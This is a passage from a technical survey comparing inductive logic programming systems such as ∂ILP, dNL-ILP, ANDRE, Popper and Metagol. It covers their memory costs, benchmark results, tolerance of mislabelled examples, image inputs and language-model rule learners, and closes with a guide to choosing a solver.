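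Familiar names helped. Students who recognised a relation scored higher, though understanding the program may have made it easier to name. Telling them to think of a name first made no difference. The helper predicate had at most a small effect. For "great-grandparent", where it reduces eight rules to three, it raised scores by about 1.6 points, but only when the names were meaningless and the naming came last. The evidence for this was weak (p = 0.09). *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) draws a similar conclusion from an earlier study by the same group, which only partly confirmed that shorter, better structured programs are easier to understand.

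In the second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues tested rules that Metagol had learned. They disguised "grandparent" as a fictitious chemistry problem and gave it to 43 students. One group of 22 first tried to work out the rule from examples, and only one student succeeded. The other 21 students in that group averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new cases, and 5.24 after seeing Metagol's rules. The second group, also of 21, saw the rules immediately and averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from the first group's 5.24.

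So people could apply a learned program that they could not find themselves. But these rules were not recursive and the students knew Prolog, so the result may not extend to recursive programs or to readers who don't know Prolog. Neither experiment used rules from a differentiable system.

Learned rules can also make people worse at a task. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) tested this with two simple games and found that only short rules that were easy to carry out improved people's play. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes the limits as a "cognitive window". Rules can do harm if learning them requires searching more possibilities than working memory can hold. They don't help if carrying them out takes as much mental effort as a simpler solution that needs less background knowledge.

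The second limit particularly affects recursive rules, because even a short program can take many steps to work through by hand. A list of what each helper does can reduce this work. Muggleton and colleagues suggest showing examples of a predicate when someone is slow to name it. For Metagol's even_1, the atoms even_1(0,2), even_1(1,3) and even_1(2,4) make it easy to guess "plus two", and the user can then rename the predicate throughout the program.

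## Estimating memory and running time

A differentiable system keeps a truth value for every ground atom, so its memory use and running time depend mainly on the number of constants. A search system tests one program at a time, so its resource use depends more on how many programs it has to try. A user can estimate resource use for both systems before starting a run.

### What ∂ILP stores

Evans and Grefenstette call ∂ILP "undoubtedly a memory intensive solution" and give formulas for the two largest groups of numbers it stores. Suppose there are P predicates, C constants and T rounds of forward chaining, and let K be the number of clause pairs, added up over all the learned predicates. The number of truth values is at most

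n = P × C² + 1

where the extra 1 is for an atom that is always false. The first group holds truth values for each clause pair in each round, which takes

2 × n × T × K

numbers. The second group holds working values. For each clause, ∂ILP looks up the two body atoms and multiplies their values, and it repeats this for every constant that the extra variable can stand for. This takes

3 × n × C × K

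numbers. For "less than" on the numbers 0 to 3, there are two predicates, three rounds and 464 clause pairs, so n is 33. The formulas give 91,872 and 183,744 numbers. The next table keeps everything the same except the number of constants, and assumes four bytes per number.

| Constants | n | First group | Second group | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 91,872 | 183,744 | 1.1 MB |
| 10 | 201 | 559,584 | 2.8 million | 13 MB |
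| 50 | 5,001 | 13.9 million | 348 million | 1.4 GB |
| 100 | 20,001 | 55.7 million | 2.78 billion | 11.4 GB |
| 200 | 80,001 | 223 million | 22.3 billion | 90 GB |

Doubling the number of constants multiplies the second group by about eight, because n grows with C² and the formula contains another factor of C. With 100 constants, the second group alone takes 11.1 GB. With about 160, it would fill a graphics card with 46 GB of memory.

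Three rounds would also be too few for a line of 100 numbers. The rule that joins two lt atoms needs eight rounds to reach lt(0,99), and the rules that add one step at a time need 99. With 99 rounds, the first group grows to 1.84 billion numbers, or 7.3 GB. The second formula omits T, which is correct only if all rounds share the same working space. Calculating gradients usually requires keeping the working values from every round, so the real total could be several times higher.

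The second formula counts working values separately for all 464 pairs, although each value depends on only one clause. Computing each of the 66 clauses once and reusing the results would cut memory from 11.1 GB to about 1.6 GB. But memory would still grow with the cube of the number of constants, so the limit would rise only from about 160 constants to about 300.

Another option is to move data to the computer's main memory when the graphics card is full. *XLOG* gives the speed of the connection between the two as roughly 32 GB per second, compared with 1,000 to 3,000 GB per second within the card. Moving 11.1 GB out and back takes about 0.7 seconds, so doing this at every step adds over an hour to a run of 6,000 training steps.

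### Why ∂ILP stops at two arguments

Evans and Grefenstette limit predicates to two arguments because of memory. A three-argument predicate has C³ ground atoms and allows far more clauses. If inc and lt both had three arguments and the templates stayed the same, the base clause would have 273 candidates instead of 8 and the recursive clause 3,025 instead of 58, making 825,825 pairs. The second group would take 5.1 GB with four constants and 198 GB with ten.

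Loose templates also increase memory use. Purgał and colleagues estimate that the number of weights in ∂ILP grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of templates, so doubling the number of templates multiplies the number of weights by about 32. With generic templates, neither version of the multiples-of-five task fit on a 46 GB GPU, even with the minimum number of templates.

A rough count shows why multiples of three fitted in memory and multiples of five did not. By the ∂ILP paper's figures, multiples of five needs four learned predicates. Together with zero and succ, these give 54 candidate atoms, 1,485 two-atom bodies and 2.2 million clause pairs for each learned predicate, before any pruning. The weights take only about 35 MB. But if ∂ILP also stores one truth value for each pair, for each of the 121 ground atoms on the numbers 0 to 10, in each of 25 rounds, those values take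 about 107 GB. By the same count, multiples of three, with three learned predicates, takes 39 GB.

δILP2, which weights single literals, avoids the problem. Its 150 learned predicates have 600 places for body atoms. Each place needs a weighted average for every way of assigning 11 numbers to three variables, in each of 25 rounds. That makes 20 million numbers, or about 80 MB. Purgał and colleagues could therefore run some of their experiments on cards with only 8 GB.

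### Counting the work in dNL-ILP

dNL-ILP does not store clauses, so its cost has a simpler form. Suppose the head of a rule has a arguments and the whole rule has v variables. There are C^a ground atoms to evaluate, and C^(v−a) ways to fill the remaining variables for each. The product is C^v substitutions. For each substitution, dNL-ILP looks up L candidate atoms and computes one factor for each of them in each of R rules. One round therefore takes

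C^v × L × R

factors. The next table works this out for three of the tasks from the section on dNL-ILP, with four rules each.

| Task | Constants | Variables | Substitutions | Candidate atoms | Factors per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Less than", 0 to 4 | 5 | 3 | 125 | 18 | 9,000 |
| "Less than", 0 to 99 | 100 | 3 | 1 million | 18 | 72 million |
| Multiplication, 0 to 6 | 7 | 5 | 16,807 | 280 | 18.8 million |
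| Sorting | 40 | 4 | 2.56 million | 176 | 1.8 billion |

The number of variables matters most because it is the exponent. Multiplication on the numbers 0 to 99 uses five variables, so it would need ten billion substitutions per round. Adding candidate atoms increases the work much less, only in proportion to their number. For example, adding a second given predicate to "less than" raises L from 18 to 27, which increases the work by 50%. In ∂ILP, the same change raises the number of clause pairs from 464 to 2,970.

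### Which ground atoms dNL-ILP leaves out

Payani and Fekri also ran dNL-ILP on four standard relational datasets with hundreds or thousands of constants, where storing every ground atom is impractical. They say that for the given predicates and the target, it is usually enough to store only the atoms that appear in the background facts or the examples.

In Cora, for example, the task is to decide whether two citations refer to the same publication. The dataset has 3,079 constants, so there are about 9.5 million possible sameBib atoms, but only 70,367 are labelled. With one extra variable, evaluating all the possible atoms would take 29 billion substitutions per round, while evaluating only the labelled ones would take 217 million.

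Invented predicates are harder to restrict because no list shows which of their atoms will matter. Payani and Fekri write that the user may also have to restrict these atoms when there are too many, but they do not list the atoms they excluded from each dataset. Any restriction can affect recursion, because a recursive rule cannot derive the next atom from an intermediate one that the system has no place to store.

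### Results on relational data

Payani and Fekri measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of predicted positives that are correct, and recall is the share of true positives that the system finds. The curve shows how precision changes as the system accepts less certain predictions, and a perfect system has an area of 1. This is a better measure than accuracy when positives are rare, because a system can then be highly accurate by labeling every example negative.

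| Dataset | What the system predicts | Constants | Examples | dNL-ILP | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenesis | whether a chemical compound is active | 7,045 | 188 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Cora | whether two citations match | 3,079 | 70,367 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| IMDB | who works under whom on films | 316 | 14,505 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| UW-CSE | who advises a student | 1,209 | 16,714 | 0.51 | 0.91 |

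(The number of constants in UW-CSE comes from Sharifi and colleagues. Payani and Fekri print 7,045 for both UW-CSE and Mutagenesis, which is probably a mistake.)

The IMDB result is the best evidence that recursion helps on real data. When Payani and Fekri disallowed recursive rules, the score fell from 1.00 to 0.76, below the scores of three of the four older systems with a result on this dataset.

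The comparison on Mutagenesis and Cora is weaker because Payani and Fekri give no results there for the two strongest competitors on the other datasets. Both are boosted systems, which combine many small models. One of them, a boosted Markov logic network, attaches weights to logical rules to calculate probabilities. It scored 0.91 on UW-CSE, where dNL-ILP scored 0.51. Payani and Fekri suggest that dNL-ILP did badly on UW-CSE because negative examples greatly outnumber positive ones, and note that some other studies reduced the number of negatives.

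On a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, dNL-ILP learned rules for the IMDB and Mutagenesis datasets in a few seconds. Each run on Cora took less than three minutes, including about a minute to build the model.

### ANDRE on knowledge bases

ANDRE trains on single inference steps, so it does not repeat the computation for each round. Its memory use and running time depend on the size of its table of substitutions, which can be much larger than the original data.

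| Dataset | Constants | Relations | Facts | Training rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, easiest version | 252 | 2 | 1,110 | 1,812,378 |
| Nations | 14 | 56 | 2,364 | 36,496 |
| UMLS (medical concepts) | 135 | 49 | 5,598 | 715,609 |
| UW-CSE | 1,209 | 15 | 2,675 | 3,861,667 |

Countries has over 1,600 training rows for every fact. The table still leaves out most combinations, since assigning 252 constants to three variables gives 16 million possible rows.

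Sharifi and colleagues compared ANDRE with its closest competitor, DFORL, and with two older systems, NeuralLP and NTPλ. NeuralLP learns weights for chains of relations, and NTPλ is a neural version of backward chaining. On the Nations and UMLS datasets, each system ranked the possible answers to a query and was scored by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

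| Measure | NTPλ | NeuralLP | DFORL | ANDRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nations, mean reciprocal rank | 0.418 | 0.565 | 0.789 | 0.831 |
| Nations, right answer first (%) | 41.8 | 52.5 | 73.9 | 79.5 |
| UMLS, mean reciprocal rank | 0.301 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.772 |
| UMLS, right answer first (%) | 30.0 | 61.3 | 71.4 | 69.3 |

ANDRE has the best mean reciprocal rank on both datasets, though DFORL more often puts the right answer first on UMLS. On Nations, ANDRE puts the right answer in the top ten for 94% of queries, but a random ranking would do so for about 71% because the dataset has only 14 constants.

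On Countries, where the target is locatedIn, Sharifi and colleagues report 100% accuracy for ANDRE on all three versions. The individual rules are less convincing. One of them is

```
locatedIn(A,B) ← neighborOf(A,C), neighborOf(B,C)
```

This rule would imply that France is in Poland, since both border Germany. Yet its training accuracy is 99.25%, and the best rule listed reaches only 99.27%. Nearly all the rows are probably negative, so a rule that almost never applies scores about as well as a correct one. Accuracy on the rows is therefore a poor measure of whether a rule is right, and the 100% presumably comes from a different test.

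The running times, in minutes, vary widely between systems.

| Dataset | ANDRE | DFORL | NeuralLP | NTPλ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, easiest version | 3.6 | 11 | 0.1 | 30.1 |
| Countries, middle version | 3.2 | 8 | 0.1 | 43.2 |
| Countries, hardest version | 5.5 | 88.4 | 0.1 | 252.4 |
| Nations | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 600.4 |
| UMLS | 3.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 | 150.4 |

ANDRE is faster than DFORL on four of the five datasets and takes twice as long on the fifth, Nations. Sharifi and colleagues ran ANDRE on an RTX 5090, a much newer card than the one Payani and Fekri used, and do not say whether they timed the other systems on the same machine.

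Much larger datasets need a different way of storing relations. *GLIDR* (2025) describes a differentiable rule learner that uses sparse matrices, which store only nonzero entries. The learner could load a dataset with 123,182 entities on a 24 GB card, whereas a full table for one two-argument relation would take 61 GB. But training on that dataset would have been impractically slow.

### How the cost of search grows

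The earlier bound on Popper's search space depends on the number of predicates, variables, body atoms and rules, but not on the number of constants. The next table gives the factor by which each quantity grows when one setting of the "less than" task changes, starting from 100 constants, three variables and at most two rules. Popper's rule bodies have at most two atoms, as in ∂ILP.

| Change | ∂ILP, working memory | dNL-ILP, work per round | Popper, possible programs |
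|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many constants | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| One more given predicate | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| A fourth variable | 231 | 178 | 30 |
| A third body atom | not possible | 1 | 33 |
| A third rule | not possible | 1.5 | 513 |

Allowing longer programs can increase Popper's running time the most. The limit of two rules allows about 1.2 million programs, and a limit of three allows 608 million. If Popper had to test them all at a thousandth of a second each, the search would take 20 minutes with two rules and a week with three. For dNL-ILP, adding rules and atoms takes little extra memory and time, but adding constants and variables takes much more.

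Actual searches are much shorter than these bounds because each failed program rules out others. Cropper and Morel tested Popper on two problems with about 10^6 and 10^16 possible rules. Unlike ∂ILP and some search systems, Popper does not have to list the possible rules before it starts.

### Why constants matter less to Popper

Popper uses the constants only when it tests a program, and Prolog looks up facts as needed. To prove lt(0,99) with the rule lt(A,B) ← inc(A,C), lt(C,B), Prolog follows the inc facts from 0 to 99. Testing the correct program on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 takes about 340,000 calls to lt, and the user can reduce this by giving Popper only a small selection of the pairs. dNL-ILP evaluates a million substitutions in every round, most of which contribute nothing.

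The background knowledge can include rules as well as facts, which saves more space. Cropper and Dumančić point out that one line of Prolog defines addition for all natural numbers, while a table for n numbers needs n³ entries. For the numbers 0 to 99, that is a million. Popper can use the one-line definition directly, so it can work with infinitely many constants.

Constants still affect the time per test. A candidate with poorly connected variables can make Prolog try many combinations of constants, and a recursive candidate can follow a cycle in the data until it reaches the time limit. With a limit of one second, a thousand candidates that reach it add about 17 minutes.

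### Popper's times and the size of recursive programs

Cropper and colleagues used symmetry breaking and Shrinker to cut some running times from an hour or more to seconds, but these are best cases, not typical times for learning a recursive program.

The recursive programs Popper has learned are small. One of the larger ones checks whether a list is sorted, which takes about nine atoms in two rules if the program compares neighbouring elements. dNL-ILP's two sorting rules contain 12 atoms, and a tidied version of δILP2's program for multiples of five contains 17 atoms in six rules.

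Program size alone exaggerates the difference, because the same relation can have a shorter definition under different limits. With six variables, Popper could express multiples of five in nine atoms:

```
buzz(A) ← zero(A)
buzz(A) ← buzz(B), succ(B,C), succ(C,D), succ(D,E), succ(E,F), succ(F,A)
```

Six variables and up to six body atoms allow about 3.6 × 10^15 programs with at most two rules. Popper's constraints would remove most of them, but it is hard to predict how long searching the rest would take.

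Splitting the task is a more reliable way to reduce memory use and running time. If two predicates each have a million possible definitions, learning them one after the other means searching two lists of a million instead of 10^12 combinations. Borys and Stepanova did this with their robot, adding each set of learned rules to the background before learning the next.

Magiera and colleagues likewise start with addition and build up to subtraction, multiplication and division. Their two-atom rules also keep each search small. If all the predicates have two arguments, p predicates give 81p² possible rules, or 8,100 for ten predicates.

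## Choosing a solver on clean and on mislabelled examples

The most direct comparison on recursive tasks comes from the ∂ILP paper. Evans and Grefenstette gave ∂ILP and Metagol the same 20 tasks, with error-free examples and 24 hours per task on a standard workstation. Metagol solved 17 tasks. ∂ILP solved all 20 in at least some of its runs, although only one run in ten succeeded on the multiples-of-three task.

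### Where Metagol failed

Metagol ran out of time on finding relatives in a family tree, connected nodes in a graph, and nodes on a cycle. The paper marks the relatives task as non-recursive, which must be a mistake, since relatives can be any number of steps apart. It also marks finding nodes with a neighbour of the same colour as recursive, though this task needs no recursion. Correcting these two labels makes the results easy to sort.

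| Type of task | Tasks | Metagol | ∂ILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recursion needed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Recursion over numbers or lists | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Recursion over graphs or family trees | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All three failures were the infinite loops mentioned earlier, and the connected-nodes task shows how they arise. Gao and colleagues, who reused the tasks for DFOL, list the edges of the training graph as a→b, b→c, c→d and b→a. Suppose Metagol has a limit of one clause and tries the recursive rule alone:

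```
connected(A,B) ← edge(A,C), connected(C,B)
```

To prove connected(a,b), the search follows the edge from a to b and then must prove connected(b,b). The route through c and d is a dead end, so the search backtracks and follows the edge from b to a. It must then prove connected(a,b) again, so the proof starts over. A family tree has no such cycle, but a chain of relatives can go from parent to child and back to the same parent.

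### Whether a loop check or Popper would help

A loop check would end all three loops. If a goal recurs inside its own proof, the solver can abandon that branch without losing any solutions, because any circular proof has a shorter version without the circle. With four nodes there are only 16 possible "connected" goals, so every branch must end. Some Prolog systems get the same effect from tabling, which stores each goal and its answers. Metagol would still have to find the right program, but "connected" needs the same two rules as "less than", which it learned without trouble.

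Popper has a time limit for each candidate program, which helps less but is probably enough for connected nodes. With the base rule first and the edges in the order above, the correct program finishes on all 16 pairs of nodes, so the limit affects only wrong candidates.

On the other two tasks, the correct program can loop. In the training graph for cycles, node d is not on a cycle, but it has an edge to e, and e and f point to each other. When Prolog checks whether d leads back to itself, it goes back and forth between e and f forever. The family data contains two separate families, and the search for a link between them also never ends. These are negative examples, so Popper has to test them, and it would reject the correct program for running too long. Popper would therefore need tabling for both tasks. The cycle task also needs an invented "path" predicate, which the original Popper could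 not create.

A search system could also test its candidates by forward chaining for a fixed number of rounds, as ∂ILP does, so the three failures are not evidence for gradient descent.

### What the comparison leaves out

Evans and Grefenstette also name problems that Metagol can solve and ∂ILP cannot. One is a chess strategy problem that needs predicates with three arguments, and another is a robot waiter problem that is too large for ∂ILP's memory. The 20 tasks include no such problems because Evans and Grefenstette tested only problems with small training sets. A set of tasks chosen to suit Metagol could have reversed the result.

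The two systems also received different help. Metagol's metarules fix the form of the recursion, while ∂ILP's templates fix the number of helper predicates. Evans and Grefenstette acknowledge that this makes a direct comparison difficult. A fairer test would give both systems the same information about the solution, or at least measure how long an expert needs to prepare each task.

### How later papers report ∂ILP

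Later papers often use ∂ILP as a baseline, and their results for the same task can differ widely. "Even" is the clearest case.

| Source | Result for ∂ILP on "even" | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and Grefenstette | 100% of runs with the helper "odd", 48.5% with "plus two" | 200 runs each, tailored templates |
| Gao and colleagues, 2022 | correct with 10 numbers, 0% accuracy with 20 | one result for each size |
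| Purgał and colleagues | 70% of runs | generic templates |
| Sharifi and colleagues | 0% accuracy | one result, citing the DFORL paper |
| Gao and colleagues, 2026 | recall of 1.00 | the rules printed in the ∂ILP paper |

The failure in the ANDRE paper probably comes from the test with 20 numbers. Gao and colleagues had separate rows for 10 and 20 numbers in 2022, but Sharifi and colleagues have a single row called "Even", and the successful result seems to be missing.

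Gao and colleagues attribute ∂ILP's failure on 20 numbers to memory use, but this is doubtful. Under the formula in the previous section, the "plus two" template would need about 59 MB for working values, or roughly 600 MB if training keeps them for ten rounds, and their computer had 24 GB. A looser template or too few rounds of forward chaining could explain the failure, since the correct program reaches even(18) only in round 10.

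Sharifi and colleagues write that ANDRE outperforms ∂ILP on their ten classical tasks, but in their table ∂ILP fails only on "even". If that entry were corrected to a success, ∂ILP, DFORL and ANDRE would all have ten out of ten. The ten tasks also leave out multiples of three and five, on which the 2026 paper lists DFORL's programs as incomplete. With those two added and "even" corrected, ∂ILP would lead DFORL by twelve tasks to ten.

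The papers also measure different things:

- In the DFOL paper, "accuracy" is the share of positive test examples that the program covers. A program that called everything true would score 100%, although Gao and colleagues guard against this by keeping only rules that make no mistakes on the training facts.
- In the ANDRE paper, accuracy is the share of all examples, positive and negative, that the system labels correctly.
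- The γILP paper averages its own system over ten runs but scores ∂ILP on published rules, which come from successful runs. ∂ILP therefore gets 1.00 on multiples of three, where nine runs in ten fail.
- A dash means 0% accuracy in the DFOL and ANDRE tables, but a recall between 0 and 1 in the γILP table.

The γILP paper also gives ∂ILP a recall of 0.50 on "husband" because the printed rules are incomplete, but all 200 of the original runs passed their test.

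*Rule Learning by Modularity* (2022) ran the public code for ∂ILP and dNL-ILP on a task with vector inputs. dNL-ILP learned the target only for vectors shorter than 15, and produced no recognisable rules beyond that. The ∂ILP code could not handle the task. For choosing between these systems, a small trial on the user's own data is therefore a better guide than a published ranking.

### Mislabelled examples in ∂ILP

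A single wrong label can rule out the correct program for the original Metagol and Popper, but ∂ILP only minimises an average error. To test how much this helps, Evans and Grefenstette mislabelled a fixed share of the examples before training and kept those labels throughout. The table shows the mean squared error on test data, which equals the share of wrong answers if all the predictions are 0 or 1.

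| Task | 5% mislabelled | 10% | 20% | 30% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.071 | 0.753 |
| Connected nodes | 0 | 0.005 | 0.079 | 0.250 | 0.833 |
| List membership | 0 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.034 | 0.182 |
| Predecessor | 0 | 0 | 0.117 | 0.425 | 0.727 |
| Undirected edge | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.032 | 0.499 |
| Son | 0 | 0.065 | 0.171 | 0.400 | 0.504 |

The paper's text reports perfect results on five of the six tasks with 10% of examples mislabelled, but its table shows only four, with the connected-nodes task very close to perfect.

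∂ILP has almost no capacity to memorise wrong labels. It also derives intermediate facts itself, so a wrong label on one fact does not spread to others, whereas in DFOL and ANDRE it would spread through the table of body atoms.

The overall share of wrong labels can be misleading when positive examples are rare. "Less than" on ten numbers has 45 positive and 55 negative examples. If 10% of each group have their labels flipped, about 40 of the 46 examples labelled positive are correct. "Son" has only three positive examples among 81 pairs of people. If all the other pairs are negative examples, flipping 10% of the labels adds about eight false positives, which outnumber the true ones. This probably explains why "son" is the first task where performance drops, although it needs no recursion.

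### Mislabelled examples in DFOL and ANDRE

Much more surprisingly, Gao and colleagues report that DFOL reaches 100% accuracy on "less than" with up to 95% of the examples mislabelled. When they flipped every label, DFOL learned "greater than", as expected. Flipping 95% of the labels produces almost the same data, so a learner that follows its labels should still learn something close to the opposite relation. ∂ILP does this at 90%, with an error of 0.753. DFOL also kept only rules with a precision of 1, which the correct rules could not have reached on such labels. Therefore, either the mislabelling rate must mean something else, or precision must have been measured on clean facts.

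Sharifi and colleagues found nothing like this robustness when they compared DFOL's successor, DFORL, with ANDRE. They used synthetic data in which every candidate atom had a random value between 0 and 1, and flipped some of the labels. The target had one, two or three non-recursive rules.

| Rules in the target | Examples | ANDRE recovered the rules | ANDRE failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10%, 20% and 25% mislabelled | 30% |
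| 2 | 500 | 5%, 15% and 25% | 35% and 45% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 5%, 10% and 15% | 20% and 25% |

With some labels wrong, ANDRE succeeded in 9 of the 14 cases and DFORL in one, which had a single rule and 10% of the labels wrong. In a matching experiment with correct labels, ANDRE recovered the rules in 11 of 14 cases and DFORL in only 2. The wrong labels therefore made little difference to DFORL, and its main difficulty was the uncertain inputs or the form of the rules.

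The accuracy figures from this experiment appear to understate the quality of the learned rules. With two rules and 25% of the labels wrong, ANDRE recovered the correct rules but had a test accuracy of only 0.72. A model with 95% accuracy would score almost the same if a quarter of the test labels were also wrong: 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.725. The test labels therefore seem to contain errors at about the same rate as the training labels.

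None of these results cover ANDRE learning a recursive target from mislabelled examples. In that case, its table would contain errors in the body atoms as well as in the labels, so ANDRE could do worse.

### How search systems handle wrong labels

Sharifi and colleagues still describe search systems, including Popper, as sensitive to wrong labels. This is true of the original versions, but a search system can also accept some errors if its goal allows them, which can be done in at least three ways.

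A later version of Popper searches for the program with the fewest atoms and errors combined. One example task is learning "less than" on the numbers 0 to 9, with five positive and five negative examples mislabelled and all neighbouring pairs labelled correctly.

| Program | Atoms | Errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Base rule only | 2 | 36 | 38 |
| Both rules | 5 | 10 | 15 |

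The correct program has the lowest total of atoms and errors. Any further rule would add at least two atoms, so it would have to remove at least three errors to lower the total, and a rule that covers only one or two mislabelled pairs cannot do that.

This method needs enough examples. On the numbers 0 to 3, the base rule misses only three positive examples, so its total is 2 + 3 = 5. The full program's total is also 5, so the two tie even when every label is correct. For "son", a rule with three atoms removes at most three errors, so its total is no lower than that of an empty program.

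Search also becomes slower, because the solver can rule out fewer programs after each failure. If lt(0,1) is wrongly labelled as negative, the original Popper finds that lt(A,B) ← inc(A,B) entails it and discards every program containing that rule, including the correct one. A version that accepts errors has to compare totals instead. For example, once it has found a program with a total of 15, it can discard a program that misses 20 positive examples, along with all its specialisations, which miss at least as many.

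ILASP, another system based on answer set programming, lets the user attach a penalty to each example and minimises the length of the program plus the penalties for examples the program gets wrong. This is useful for a task like "son", which has few positive examples, because the user can give those examples a higher penalty.

A version of Metagol learns from small random samples of the examples and keeps the program that does best on the rest. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a sample of ten examples has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of containing no errors, and seven samples give a 95% chance that at least one is clean. If 20% are wrong, reaching the same 95% chance takes 27 samples. Each sample also has to contain chains long enough to require the recursive rule.

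Wrong labels are a reason to avoid the original Metagol and Popper, but not search-based systems in general. The case for a gradient-based system is stronger when the facts themselves are uncertain, because it can use a value such as 0.8 directly.

### Images as input

Evans and Grefenstette tested ∂ILP on uncertain facts using the handwritten digits from the section on extracting rules. For a picture of a 2, the digit network might assign 0.8 to image(2) and 0.1 each to image(4) and image(5). ∂ILP used these numbers as its starting truth values.

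In the task of judging whether the left digit is smaller, the researchers removed some pairs of digits from training completely, such as a 2 next to a 4. Since the digit network was right 98% of the time and had to read two digits, they counted a run as successful if it got at least 96% of the test pairs right. ∂ILP still worked well with 70% of the pairs missing, though some runs failed because of their starting weights. An ordinary neural network did steadily worse as they removed more pairs.

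A search system could have used the same digit network by taking the most likely digit in each picture. About 4% of the pairs would then contain a misread digit, though some of those mistakes would not change the answer. A version of Popper that tolerates a few errors should cope with this. Gradient descent has an advantage over search when no trained digit network exists and the system has to learn to recognise digits from the logic task's labels.

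Evans and Grefenstette kept most of the digit network but let ∂ILP's training decide which symbol each picture stood for. When learning "predecessor", the system assigned each digit n to the symbol 9 − n, so that 0 became 9 and 1 became 8, which let it define predecessor using the given successor relation. The answers were correct, but a reader who didn't know the symbols were reversed would misunderstand the rule.

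The γILP system goes further by sorting the pictures into ten groups without digit labels. It can also learn which pictures of coloured shapes belong to a class. In the best of ten runs on three such tasks, it classified 75%, 100% and 100% of 30 test pictures correctly, but the rules it learned were not recursive.

A neural model can also describe the picture and pass its description to a search system. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction by Bridging Inductive Logic Programming* (2025) does this with a language model that can read images and with Metagol as the search system. The method usually finishes within ten seconds. Replacing Metagol with Popper made the results worse, which the researchers attribute to Popper's less restricted search space. ILASP could not finish within the limit of five minutes per problem. Metagol's metarules are therefore an advantage when they suit the task and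 the solver has to answer quickly.

### Language models as rule learners

Language models can also write recursive logic programs directly from examples. Gandarela, Carvalho and Freitas found in 2025 that the models they tested did well on simple programs but struggled with long chains of predicates. Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *ALBI* by using Prolog to check each program and report its mistakes to the model. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 error-free tasks from Popper's collection, some of them recursive. All three models and Popper solved all 30.

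| System | Average attempts | With meaningless predicate names | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | 6.8 | no effect | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.7 | 2.6 | 334 |
| GPT 5.4 Pro | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1,632 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 398 |

The models still solved every task when the researchers replaced predicate names such as "parent" with codes such as p1, so the models did not depend on meaningful names. But the tasks are public, and a model may recognise a familiar problem by its structure. The language bias was again unequal. Unlike Popper, the models needed no limits on variables, atoms and rules, and they could use list notation and inequality tests.

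In the γILP paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved all 20 ∂ILP tasks with the predicate names hidden. GPT-5 solved 18. It failed on "husband" and "uncle", which had data on 2,102 people, but solved both when given only the first 50 facts.

A language model does not guarantee the smallest program, and its failure to find a program does not prove that none exists. Its programs need the same checks as any others. When GPT-o3 learned multiples of five from pictures, it produced a program that accepts only 0 and 5. Gao and colleagues count this as correct, which it is for the numbers 0 to 9, but it has no recursion and misses 10. In ALBI, GPT 5.4 Pro broke a correct program while shortening it, because the task had no negative examples to reveal the mistake. ALBI also assumes that every label is correct, though Benterki and colleagues plan to add the kind of scoring that Popper uses for noisy data.

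### Which solver to try first

Users often know part of the answer, such as one of the rules or a list of likely ones. The experiments in *Logic of Hypotheses* showed that this knowledge is awkward to build into ∂ILP. In a search system, the user can usually add it as background rules, metarules or constraints.

| Situation | First choice | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Clean facts, small program, form of the rule unknown | Popper | Set the limits on variables and rules high enough |
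| Clean facts, form of the recursion known | Metagol | Add a loop check if the data contains cycles |
| The user needs the smallest program, or proof that none exists within set limits | Popper | The guarantee requires correct labels and candidates that finish in time |
| Some wrong labels | A version of Popper or ILASP that accepts errors, or ∂ILP if a small template fits | Count how many of the positive labels are likely to be false |
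| Long rule bodies, few constants and variables | dNL-ILP | Run several seeds and test the extracted rules |
| Many constants | Popper with a selection of the examples | Candidates that try too many combinations of constants |
| Images, with a reliable classifier | The classifier, followed by search | Misread images act like wrong facts |
| Images, with no labels for the objects in them | A differentiable system trained together with the classifier | The symbols may not mean what they seem to |
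| A quick first draft | A language model with a Prolog check | Test on larger inputs and include negative examples |
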